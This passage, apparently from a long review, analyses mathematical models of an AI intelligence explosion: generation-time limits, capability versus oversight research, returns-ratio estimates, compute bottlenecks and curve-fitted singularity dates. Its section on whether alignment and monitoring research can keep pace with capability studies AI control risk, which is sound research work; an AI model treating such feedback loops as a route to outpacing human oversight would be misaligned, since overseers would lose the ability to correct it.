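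The argument from shrinking doubling times works for the continuous power law because each term in the sum covers exactly one doubling. In models that advance in steps, each term covers a whole step, so Ord uses doubling time to test for super-exponential growth and generation time to test for a singularity.

He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These reports could never settle the matter, because the theorem depends on all future generations, but they would still be useful. A long record of falling generation times would at least show how low they had already gone.

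### What a fixed delay does

The result does not depend on capability rising in jumps. Li and colleagues keep growth continuous but assume that an improvement speeds up research only after a delay D, for instance because developers have to train and deploy a new model first. Their equation is

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) (kA(t−D))^λ

where c and k are constants. Research labour depends on the AI systems of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current level of A.

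Setting B = A^β simplifies this. By the chain rule, dB/dt = βA^(β−1) dA/dt, so the powers of A(t) cancel and leave

dB/dt = K B(t−D)^r

where K = βck^λ. With a delay of three months, the growth of B over the first three months depends only on values from before the start. Those values are finite, so B is still finite after three months. Its growth over the next three months depends only on the three just completed, so B is again finite, and the argument can continue for ever. Any fixed delay therefore removes the singularity, for every value of r. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds when ideas arrive at random times.

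If r is greater than 1, growth is still super-exponential. In the long run, each delay roughly raises B to the power r, which multiplies log B, and therefore log A, by r. Li and colleagues use r = 1.386, from Chan and colleagues' central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (This r is close to the p of 1.39 used earlier only because β is close to 1.) With a three-month delay, log A doubles about every

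3 × ln 2/ln 1.386 = 6.37 months

At that pace, A would rise from a thousand to a million, then to a trillion, then to 10^24, with each step taking 6.4 months. A delay removes the singularity but doesn't make growth manageable. The doubling time of log A is proportional to the delay, so with a one-week delay log A would double about every 15 days.

Li and colleagues warn that the proof doesn't cover systems with an additional channel through which improvements act instantly. Even a very small channel of this kind would bring the singularity back when r > 1. Suppose that 1% of research labour benefits from every improvement at once and the other 99% only after the delay. Then A grows at least 0.01^λ times as fast as it would with no delay, and multiplying a growth law by a constant doesn't affect whether it has a singularity.

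### Whether generation times can keep falling

The strongest argument for a minimum generation time is that new models need training. Pre-training a leading model took about three months in 2025, according to Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

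The argument is that developers can use part of their progress to shorten training. If new algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time. Forethought's median estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, needed to halve the training time. In the power law, this lowers p from 1 + 1/5 to 1 + 1/6 and makes the wait for the singularity 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios much more, because if one doubling were otherwise enough, it would raise the number to two.

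This reasoning assumes that training time can be halved again and again. If it can, the generation times add up to a finite total. For example, if each generation doubles software and the first takes three months, halving the generation time every six generations gives a total of about 27 months. But the note doesn't show that training time could keep falling towards zero. According to the note, retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't split training across enough chips.

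Forethought also built spreadsheet models in which AI suddenly takes over all AI research. In one case, where software has to double three times for the pace to double, the time to infinity is 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it is 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days and 10 months if that run takes 30 days. But in the version with retraining, the AI trains continually, and each day's training immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Retraining therefore slows the feedback without imposing a minimum delay, so the model can't show that an explosion would still happen if there were one.

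Forethought's longer report makes a similar case. If training algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a developer could make training three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain to spend on a larger model. The report concludes that as long as each run is somewhat faster than the last, training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". But a singularity would require infinitely many runs to fit into a finite time, and shorter runs don't guarantee that. If the nth run takes 1 + 1/n months, runs keep getting shorter but never take less than a month. If it takes 1/n months, run lengths do approach zero, but the total time still grows without limit.

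The report also argues that AI could improve without long training runs. Developers could work on prompts, short fine-tuning runs or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work with copies of itself. It cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped in a particular domain as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as an increase of about a hundredfold. Developers would also have strong incentives to find these improvements if training became the bottleneck.

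Ord accepts that some loops are very fast, but thinks the fastest ones cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. A system might redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but if it kept doing so, it would probably make some gains and then run out of improvements, because the model inside would stay the same. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the loops similarly, with the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories.

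If he is right, combining fast and slow loops doesn't help produce a singularity. Suppose that better scaffolding can improve any given model by at most a factor of 100, and that training a new model always takes at least a month. The scaffolding loop might run infinitely many times in a month, but its gains have a limit. The training loop's gains have no such limit, but it can run only finitely many times before any date. Each loop fails a different condition of the theorem, and A stays finite at every date. A singularity would require either unlimited gains without training or training times that shrink towards zero fast enough.

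A hundredfold improvement from scaffolding would be a major event, but the theorem concerns whether such improvements can continue for ever, and the large gains that Forethought cites don't settle that. Ord's claim that such improvements would soon run out is also a judgement, with no measurements behind it. He is sceptical about more than singularities, and said in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

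Both of Forethought's analyses appeared more than a year before Ord's paper, so they don't reply to it directly. A defender could accept that generation times have a minimum and still expect something close to the continuous model, if the minimum is low enough. With a one-day minimum, Solomonoff's loop would follow the original schedule for ten generations, until computing was 1,024 times faster. After that, computing speed would double every day, increasing about a thousandfold every ten days. In practice, whether the minimum is one day or three months matters far more than whether the model has a singularity.

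### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely and that each generation could plausibly improve A by a constant percentage. (If each generation added a constant amount instead, A would eventually grow linearly.) An intelligence explosion would then go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off near a ceiling.

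Suppose that each generation doubles A, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later one is 10% shorter until the generation time reaches a minimum of one month. An analyst who extrapolated the shrinking generation times during the super-exponential phase would predict a singularity at month 120. The extrapolation is accurate until about month 110, when A is 17 million times its starting level and the minimum takes effect. From then on, A doubles every month, so it never reaches a singularity. At month 120, it is about 9 billion times its starting level.

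In practice, the change would probably be more gradual. Ord expects the growth rate to rise more slowly as generation times approach their minimum, so no simple super-exponential curve would fit the whole phase.

The growing complexity of the AI systems themselves could also set the final ceiling. An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence, and explosions that began with different AI systems might stop at different levels.

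## Models in which several quantities drive one another

The models in the last section had one growing quantity, A, and every other measure was a function of A. But automated researchers would produce several things at once, each with its own growth law. One of these can then go to infinity while another that depends on it stays finite.

### One quantity feeding another

Li and colleagues divide an automated workforce between two kinds of research. A fixed share of it improves AI capability, A. The rest improves a second quantity, S, which they think of as oversight: the ability to align, control and monitor AI systems. With the constants gathered into c₁ and c₂, their equations are

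dA/dt = c₁ A^(1+ε)

dS/dt = c₂ S^(1−β_S) A^(λ_S)

Here ε = λ − β is the amount by which the exponent p exceeds 1. For A, λ is the return to labour and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find; λ_S and β_S are the corresponding exponents for S. The first equation does not depend on S, so A has its usual singularity at t* whenever ε is positive.

The behaviour of S depends on how much work gets done before t*. If ε = 0.39, from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.39), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. With each doubling of A, the labour working on S also doubles, which multiplies its monthly output by 2^(λ_S).

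If λ_S = 0.3, that factor is 1.23, so the work done on S during each doubling of A is 1.23 × 0.76 = 0.94 times the work done during the previous doubling. Terms that shrink by 6% each time have a finite sum, so S is still finite when A goes to infinity. If λ_S = 0.5, the factor is 1.41 and the product is 1.08. Each doubling of A then contributes more than the last, and S also goes to infinity at t*. At the boundary, λ_S = ε, all doublings contribute equally and S still diverges.

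In the next table, β_S = 1, both quantities start at 1, and the constants are chosen so that t* = 1 and S initially grows at a speed of 1.

| Time left until t* | A | S if λ_S = 0.3 | S if λ_S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 370 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 130,000 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 49 million | 4.5 | 22 |
| 0 | infinite | 5.3 | infinite |

In the last column, S goes to infinity on the same date as A but falls further and further behind it. Li and colleagues prove that the ratio S/A goes to zero if λ_S − β_S is less than ε, to infinity if it is greater, and to a constant if the two are equal. With λ_S = 0.5, S keeps up with A only if β_S is at most 0.11, which would mean that ideas about oversight barely become harder to find. With λ_S = 0.3, no positive β_S is low enough.

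So A can drive S without being similar to it in Ord's sense, because S depends on the whole history of A and not just on its current level. If A grew only exponentially, S would eventually pass every level for any positive λ_S, since the labour would keep growing with no time limit.

The share of labour that goes to S doesn't change which of these cases applies, but it sets the limiting ratio when λ_S − β_S equals ε exactly. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a fixed safety budget is useless. It can make a large difference before t*, and they assume, but have not proved, that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate.

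They also consider moving labour away from capability research as A rises. Diverting a constant half of it multiplies the time to the singularity by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, but doesn't remove it. To remove the singularity at Chan and colleagues' values, developers would have to divert 47% of the labour once A had grown tenfold and 85% once it had grown a thousandfold, with the share left on capability research continuing to fall as a power of A. A would then grow exponentially, but S might still not keep up with it. In one of their examples, with λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2, A grows as e^t and almost all labour ends up working on S, but S/A still shrinks towards zero.

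### Two conditions for an explosion

In that model only A feeds back into research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the feedback loop two channels and finds that both have to be strong enough.

The motivation is a flaw in the standard law, which measures research labour as a single total. Under that law, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Enough copies of a weak AI system could likewise replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

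- *capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all
- *efficiency*, ν, is the output that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

Both depend on a general level of AI technology, A:

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = cA^η

The number of human researchers, L, and the computing power that runs the AI systems, Z, are fixed. The AI systems supply labour X = νZ, measured in units of human researchers. Humans can do any task, but AI can do only a share α of tasks.

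The tasks are complements, meaning that doing one of them extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly. The elasticity of substitution σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far it does. At σ = 0 the tasks have to advance in fixed proportions. Let R be the total research that results when labour is allocated in the best way. R then has two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The lower of two ceilings applies. The first is the total supply of labour. The second is what humans could achieve if AI labour were free and unlimited, which is limited by the tasks only humans can do. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. Humans then concentrate on the other 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. With σ = 0, this makes research ten times as productive. With σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, abundant AI labour on the other tasks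 also raises output, and the ceiling is about 370 times what humans alone would produce. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 130,000 times.

These ceilings are generous, but an explosion needs them to keep rising. As A grows, the first rises as A^η and the second as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and in the long run R follows the slower of the two. Putting R into the feedback law for AI research gives two returns ratios:

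r_E = λη/β for efficiency

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability

Each ratio is the number of times its ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli proves that A has a singularity if and only if both ratios exceed 1.

A high value of r_E or r_C can't compensate for a low value of the other. Suppose λ = β = 1, r_E = 2 and r_C = 0.5. AI labour then grows as A², but research grows only as A^0.5 because the remaining human tasks limit it. The feedback law becomes dA/dt = A^0.5 up to a constant factor, so A grows with the square of time. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, because rapid progress in some tasks leaves the slow ones accounting for most of the total cost.

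When the two values are exchanged, AI can do almost every task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them and there are too few AI researchers. Rising efficiency plays the role of population growth here. Without it, the AI workforce has a fixed size and the growth rate of A keeps falling.

When both ratios exceed 1, A and ν go to infinity at t*, but α, the automated share of tasks, is another bounded measure and only approaches 1. It rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a project nearing completion. The same progress goes to infinity when measured by 1/(1 − α), the total number of tasks divided by the number that still need a human.

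An explosion in this model therefore also doesn't require full automation. Earlier work, including Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion, starts from AI that can already do all of the research. If AI could do all of it at some finite level of A, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to that case, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

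### Turning time horizons into a share of research

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ or η directly. But over a period of steady growth, each returns ratio equals one observable growth rate divided by another. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at leading developers grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns ratio for efficiency is r_E = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

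Capability is harder to measure because there is no public record of which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, in four steps.

1. Give each research task a length, the time a human expert would need, and count it in proportion to that length.
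2. Assume that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
3. Assume that the share of work in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k) once T is large. This is a Pareto tail, and k is its index.
4. Count only the part of horizon growth that comes from better software, since computing power is fixed in the model.

The third step makes the calculation possible. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of whatever work still needs a human, however long the horizon already is. Steady exponential growth in the horizon then shrinks the human share by a steady percentage each year. The horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, which is a rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to software. The result is

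r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% describes ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the data behind them are noisy and come from the past. Tadepalli stresses that the figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. This result is sturdier than the 49% because it doesn't depend on where either ratio stands relative to 1.

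### Testing the assumptions

The estimate of k rises with the threshold above which tasks are counted as part of the tail, whereas if task lengths had a Pareto tail, it would be about the same at any threshold. Tadepalli fitted k to 96 METR tasks with measured human times and got 0.52 from the tasks above one hour, 0.73 from those above two hours and 1.31 from those above four. Only 15 tasks are above four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. In a separate set of 246 programming issues, the estimate also rose with the threshold, from 0.86 to 1.87.

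A rising k suggests that long tasks are rarer than a Pareto tail would imply, but the people who built these collections kept long tasks out. Some of METR's tasks had an eight-hour limit, and the developers who supplied the programming issues were asked for ones of at most two hours. Real research includes projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. Tasks of at least that length would make up only about 0.02% of research work with k = 1.31, but nearly 2% with the index fitted above one hour.

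With the lower index alone (k = 0.52, other inputs unchanged), r_C is 1.37, so the capability condition still holds. If tasks must also advance in fixed proportions (σ = 0), r_C drops to 0.53 and the condition fails. Tadepalli's ranges include both of these values, which is why 15% of draws fail the condition even though the main estimate is well above 1.

A deeper difficulty, which also affected the linked-rates test, is that the condition concerns arbitrarily long tasks, but the data stop at 18.5 hours. If the share of work in tasks longer than T fell only as 1/ln T, each doubling of the horizon would automate a smaller part of the remaining work than the last, and the condition would fail if the horizon grew as any power of A, however high. If research tasks instead had a maximum length, AI would eventually be able to do all of them and the condition would stop mattering. Fifteen tasks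 are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Step 2 is also generous, because a system with a very long horizon can still lack a skill that some tasks of every length require. If 5% of research work stayed out of reach permanently, the human ceiling would stop rising at about 2,200 times the output of the humans alone (again with σ = 0.61). Research output could still grow enormously before reaching that ceiling, but there would be no singularity.

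Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated sources of data, but the quantities themselves can still be related. For example, the software share of horizon growth is calculated from an estimate of algorithmic progress, and faster algorithmic progress would probably also raise efficiency growth. The two conditions would then both hold more often than independent draws suggest.

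However, this can't change the result very much. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%, so both must hold together in at least 41% and at most 56% of draws, however the two are related.

The efficiency estimate matters far more. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this one growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth there were no explosions, and in the fastest fifth 85% were explosions. The estimate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four sources:

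| What the source measures | Growth rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| cost of running a model at a fixed score on science questions, net of hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| training gains that don't depend on the scale of the training run | 0.09 | 1/6 |

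The last source would give an r_E of about 0.1. Tadepalli's range for the average, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes this value because it reflects only the uncertainty within each source, not the disagreement between them. If we instead pick one of the four sources at random for each draw, using the same weights, the efficiency condition holds in about 57% of draws, almost the same as before. But one draw in six then has no chance of an explosion.

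The low figure might deserve more weight than one sixth. It comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without specific innovations, and found that nearly all of the gain came from changes that help more in larger training runs. This matters because a software explosion, by definition, happens without growth in computing power. On the other hand, the relevant quantity in the model is the efficiency of *running* AI systems. Only the first source measures that, and it covers a few openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025.

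### Estimates of the returns ratio

Other researchers have estimated the ordinary returns ratio, r = λ/β, without separating capability from efficiency. Like Tadepalli, most divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of the research behind it.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used the number of published papers in a field as a proxy for research effort, and the fall in the computing power needed for training as a proxy for software quality. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, among other software. The chess data are better in one respect, because Elo ratings are available for each year, while most AI software has only an average growth rate. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used computer vision. Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, combined several fields.

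| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, r_E only | mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI software | 1.39 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
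| Forethought, growing compute | several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, fixed compute | several fields | – | 0.5–2 |

Most central values are above 1, and most ranges include 1. But the rows are not independent evidence. The range Chan and colleagues quote matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision to two decimal places, and Li and colleagues say their paper builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Several other rows share the same data on image classifiers.

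Forethought's 1 to 4 is a judgement. Measured efficiency gains gave values around 1 to 1.6 in most of the AI fields it looked at. The report then raised these by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply training gains, such as better scaffolding, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency data miss. If Tadepalli is right, the second adjustment is a mistake, because the weaker of the two ratios decides the outcome and gains in capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency. (Tadepalli draws the line in a different place, though. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency in that model and as capability in Forethought's.)

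Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. Their other method uses OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022 instead of paper counts, but it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher than the estimate.

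The second method's estimate of r also depends heavily on what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill estimate that, in logarithms, software efficiency grows by 1.1 a year, research staff by 0.85 and computing power by 1.3. With staff as the only input, r is 1.1/0.85 = 1.29. If computing power counts for two thirds of the input, as its share of research spending suggests, total input grows by about 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.96.

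The date depends on ε = β(r − 1), so even a precise value of r would not determine it. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. The data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than they constrain λ or β separately. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.386, then β is 0.72, ε is 0.28 instead of 0.39, and the wait in the earlier illustration rises from 16.65 months to about 23. One of the results for oversight also reverses, because a λ_S of 0.3 is above 0.28 and S would now go to infinity with A.

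### The compute bottleneck

Of these values of r, only Forethought's last row accounts for the main objection to a software explosion, which is that AI researchers learn largely by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. If computing power stays fixed, additional researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill work out a mild version in which research is proportional to (computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3). With computing power fixed, eight times as many AI researchers only double the research. The ratio that has to exceed 1 is then r/3. Dividing by three puts every central estimate in the table for a particular field below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

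A stronger version sets an absolute limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula of the type economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is labour, each set to 1 today. The equal weights are this report's simplification. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour becomes unlimited, and F approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, that is 2^5 = 32, close to Forethought's limit of about 30. AI progress could become 30 times faster, but research would then stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find. With β = 1, A would eventually grow linearly.

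The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If A reduced the requirement for every experiment in proportion, the number of experiments would rise along with the number of AI researchers, and the penalty would disappear from both formulas. But this requires that useful experiments stay at a fixed level of performance. If researchers can learn what they need only from runs near the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms will not increase the number of such runs.

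Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, and the result depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted all research computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace it easily. When they counted experiments near the frontier scale instead, the estimate was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

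Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought adds that abundant AI labour could find bugs before experiments start, stop experiments once the results are clear, and choose better questions for them to test. Researchers could also turn to prompting and scaffolding, which need few large experiments.

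Another reply is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should have stopped progress long ago. This is persuasive against a formula that uses total computing power. It is much less persuasive if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs have grown too, and a developer with ten times the chips may be able to run no more such experiments than before.

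Forethought accepts that workarounds would take time. It also points out that past researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, and that a fixed scale would offer no new easy ones. For these reasons, it lowered its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which no longer clearly favours an explosion.

The feedback law also has the opposite fault, because it puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it implies unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill mention a proposal by Philip Trammell that limits how much research can achieve at a given level of software, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. They think little more can be learned from past data and that experiments would be more informative, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Only a few companies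 could run such tests at the scale that matters most.

Tadepalli's model doesn't settle this dispute, because it includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. If experiments are also an input to research, and grow as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the efficiency ratio becomes 0.92/1.15 = 0.80.

### Feedback between sectors

The compute bottleneck exists only while computing power is fixed. Better AI could also design better chips and help build more of them, and Forethought treats these as separate feedback loops. Davidson and Houlden, with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, studied such links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, AI is one sector of an economy in which innovations in each sector help the others.

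A simple pair of equations, which is not theirs, shows what links of this kind can do. Let x be the quality of software and y the quality of hardware, with these growth rates:

(dx/dt)/x = y/√x

(dy/dt)/y = x/√y

Progress in each sector gets harder as that sector advances, but the other sector speeds it up. If hardware (y) stays at 1, then software (x) follows dx/dt = √x and grows quadratically with time. The same is true of hardware if software stays at 1, so neither sector can sustain exponential growth by itself. But if both start at 1 and improve together, they stay equal, each follows dx/dt = x^1.5, and both reach infinity at t = 2.

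More generally, if the growth rates of x and y are y^b/x^a and x^c/y^d, with all four exponents positive, there is a singularity exactly when bc > ad, meaning that the help the sectors give each other outweighs their own diminishing returns. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion that includes hardware.

Unlike A and S, software (x) and hardware (y) must go to infinity on the same date, at least in continuous time, because each drives the other. Hardware has diminishing returns of its own, so it could not reach infinity with only a finite contribution from software. If the hardware loop has a minimum generation time, an explosion that depends on that loop has no singularity.

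### How strong the loop is today

The returns ratios describe the distant future of a model, when AI does nearly all the research. The present can look quite different. Suppose AI can do enough kinds of task that its labour simply adds to that of humans, so that R = L + X, and let w be the AI share of that total. In Tadepalli's model, with human staff and computing power fixed, progress speeds up at a given moment only if

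w × r_E > 1

With r_E = 1.07, AI must supply more than 93% of research labour before growth accelerates. The threshold is 72% with a ratio of 1.39 and 53% with a ratio of 1.89. Below the threshold, the growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find. Growth can therefore slow for a long time even in a model with a singularity, so weak feedback today is poor evidence that feedback won't become strong later.

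Companies publish figures that seem to bear on w. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each human workday in its research organisation, according to Li and colleagues, who caution that this isn't an estimate of effective research labour. If a day of agent time were worth a day of a researcher's, w would be 76%, which is above the threshold for a returns ratio of 1.39. If it were worth a tenth as much, w would be 24%, which is far below the threshold for every estimate in the table of returns ratios. Until someone measures what an agent day is worth, the count of agent days can't tell us much about whether w is above the threshold.

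In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency. Their approach is more direct than Tadepalli's because they focus on measuring how strongly research responds to better AI, while Tadepalli derives that response from a model of tasks. Tadepalli acknowledges that the derivation needs more assumptions but argues that it makes better use of historical data.

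## Fitting curves with a vertical asymptote to real data

Predicting a date from a model of AI research requires estimates of the returns to labour, the difficulty of new ideas and the length of a generation, and those estimates are poor. A more direct approach is to ignore the mechanism, fit a curve with a vertical asymptote to past values of a measure, and read off the asymptote's date, t*. Von Foerster and his students did this in 1960, and several people have since tried it on economic data and on AI.

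### A line that falls to zero

When p = 2, the hyperbola is A = K/(t* − t). Turning both sides upside down gives

1/A = (t* − t)/K

So if A follows this law, 1/A plotted against time is a straight line that reaches zero at t*, like the failure rate in Ord's half-life model. (For other exponents p above 1, the straight line is 1/A^(p−1).) If A grows exponentially, 1/A flattens out toward zero but never reaches it. If A follows a logistic curve, an S-shape with a ceiling, 1/A levels off above zero.

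METR's time horizons show how this plot can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5 on 7 August with 214. A straight line through the reciprocals of these two horizons reaches zero, meaning an infinite horizon, on 10 October 2025. The line implies a horizon of 77 minutes for o3, which came out between them, but METR measured 121. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, after the line reaches zero, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The reciprocals fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as they do under exponential growth.

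Any two points on a rising series give a date in this way, so a sound test needs more:

1. Choose the rival curves in advance. They should include at least an exponential, a hyperbola, a logistic curve and an exponential whose rate changes once.
2. Fit all of them on the same scale, either to the raw values or to their logarithms.
3. Fit them to the earlier data only, and compare how well they predict the later points.
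4. Report every t* that fits about as well as the best one.

The second step matters because the scale determines how much each error affects the fit. Predicting 100 when the true value is 200 is the same percentage error as predicting 1 when it is 2, but the squared error is 10,000 times larger on the raw scale. A curve fitted to raw values therefore follows the last few points closely, while a curve fitted to logarithms gives the early points equal weight.

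Holding back the latest points is a harder test than removing points at random, because a point removed from the middle has neighbours on both sides to guide the fit. It also offsets the advantage of curves with more parameters, which nearly always fit past data better.

The range in the last step may have no upper end, because an exponential is a limiting case of the hyperbola K/(t* − t)^q, where q = 1/(p − 1). As t* moves further away and q rises in proportion, the curve gets arbitrarily close to an exponential. Data from a perfectly exponential process can therefore rule out only early dates for t*.

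### Population, output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, asked whether several series give the same date for a singularity. They used world population and world economic output from year 0 to 1998, along with six share indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones, extended back to 1790.

All eight series curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which ruled out a single exponential. Fitting a hyperbola with the date of the asymptote left free did not work, because many dates gave errors within a few percent of one another. Johansen and Sornette therefore fixed the date first and plotted the logarithm of each series against the logarithm of the time remaining, so that a hyperbola would appear as a straight line. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population. Later dates fitted the recent data better and the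 early data worse.

For output and share prices, they treated the logarithm as the basic quantity, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm follows a hyperbola, the index itself rises even faster than a hyperbola, but t* stays the same.

When they let the date vary, the fit gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. They then added waves around the curve that get shorter as the date approaches, which moved the population date to 2056. They repeated this fit on eight versions of the population data, each with a few points added or removed. Seven of them gave a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. The exception was the version that stopped in 1970, when population growth peaked in their data.

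The best wavy curve for the Dow gave 2053, but this agreement with the population date is weaker than it looks. Johansen and Sornette rejected most of the Dow fits, leaving five, because some parameters fell outside ranges taken largely from earlier work on market crashes. The curve also required an exponent between 0.2 and 0.7, so the index reaches a finite level in 2053 and only its slope becomes infinite, whereas in the population fits the population itself goes to infinity.

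They interpreted the date as a change of regime, and argued that the slowdown in population growth since 1970 was an early sign of it, because friction rounds off real singularities. This makes the population claim very hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth would support it. Both curves overestimated the 2024 population. With the published parameters, which are rounded, the simple curve gives about 11 billion people and the wavy one about 13 billion, while the actual figure was 8.2 billion.

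The more specific Dow forecast was 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was around 50,000 in early 2026. Johansen and Sornette warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable close to the singularity, but the forecast was already too high more than thirty years before the date they gave for it.

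### Nordhaus's economic indicators

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) instead worked out how an approaching singularity would change the economy, and then looked for those changes in US data.

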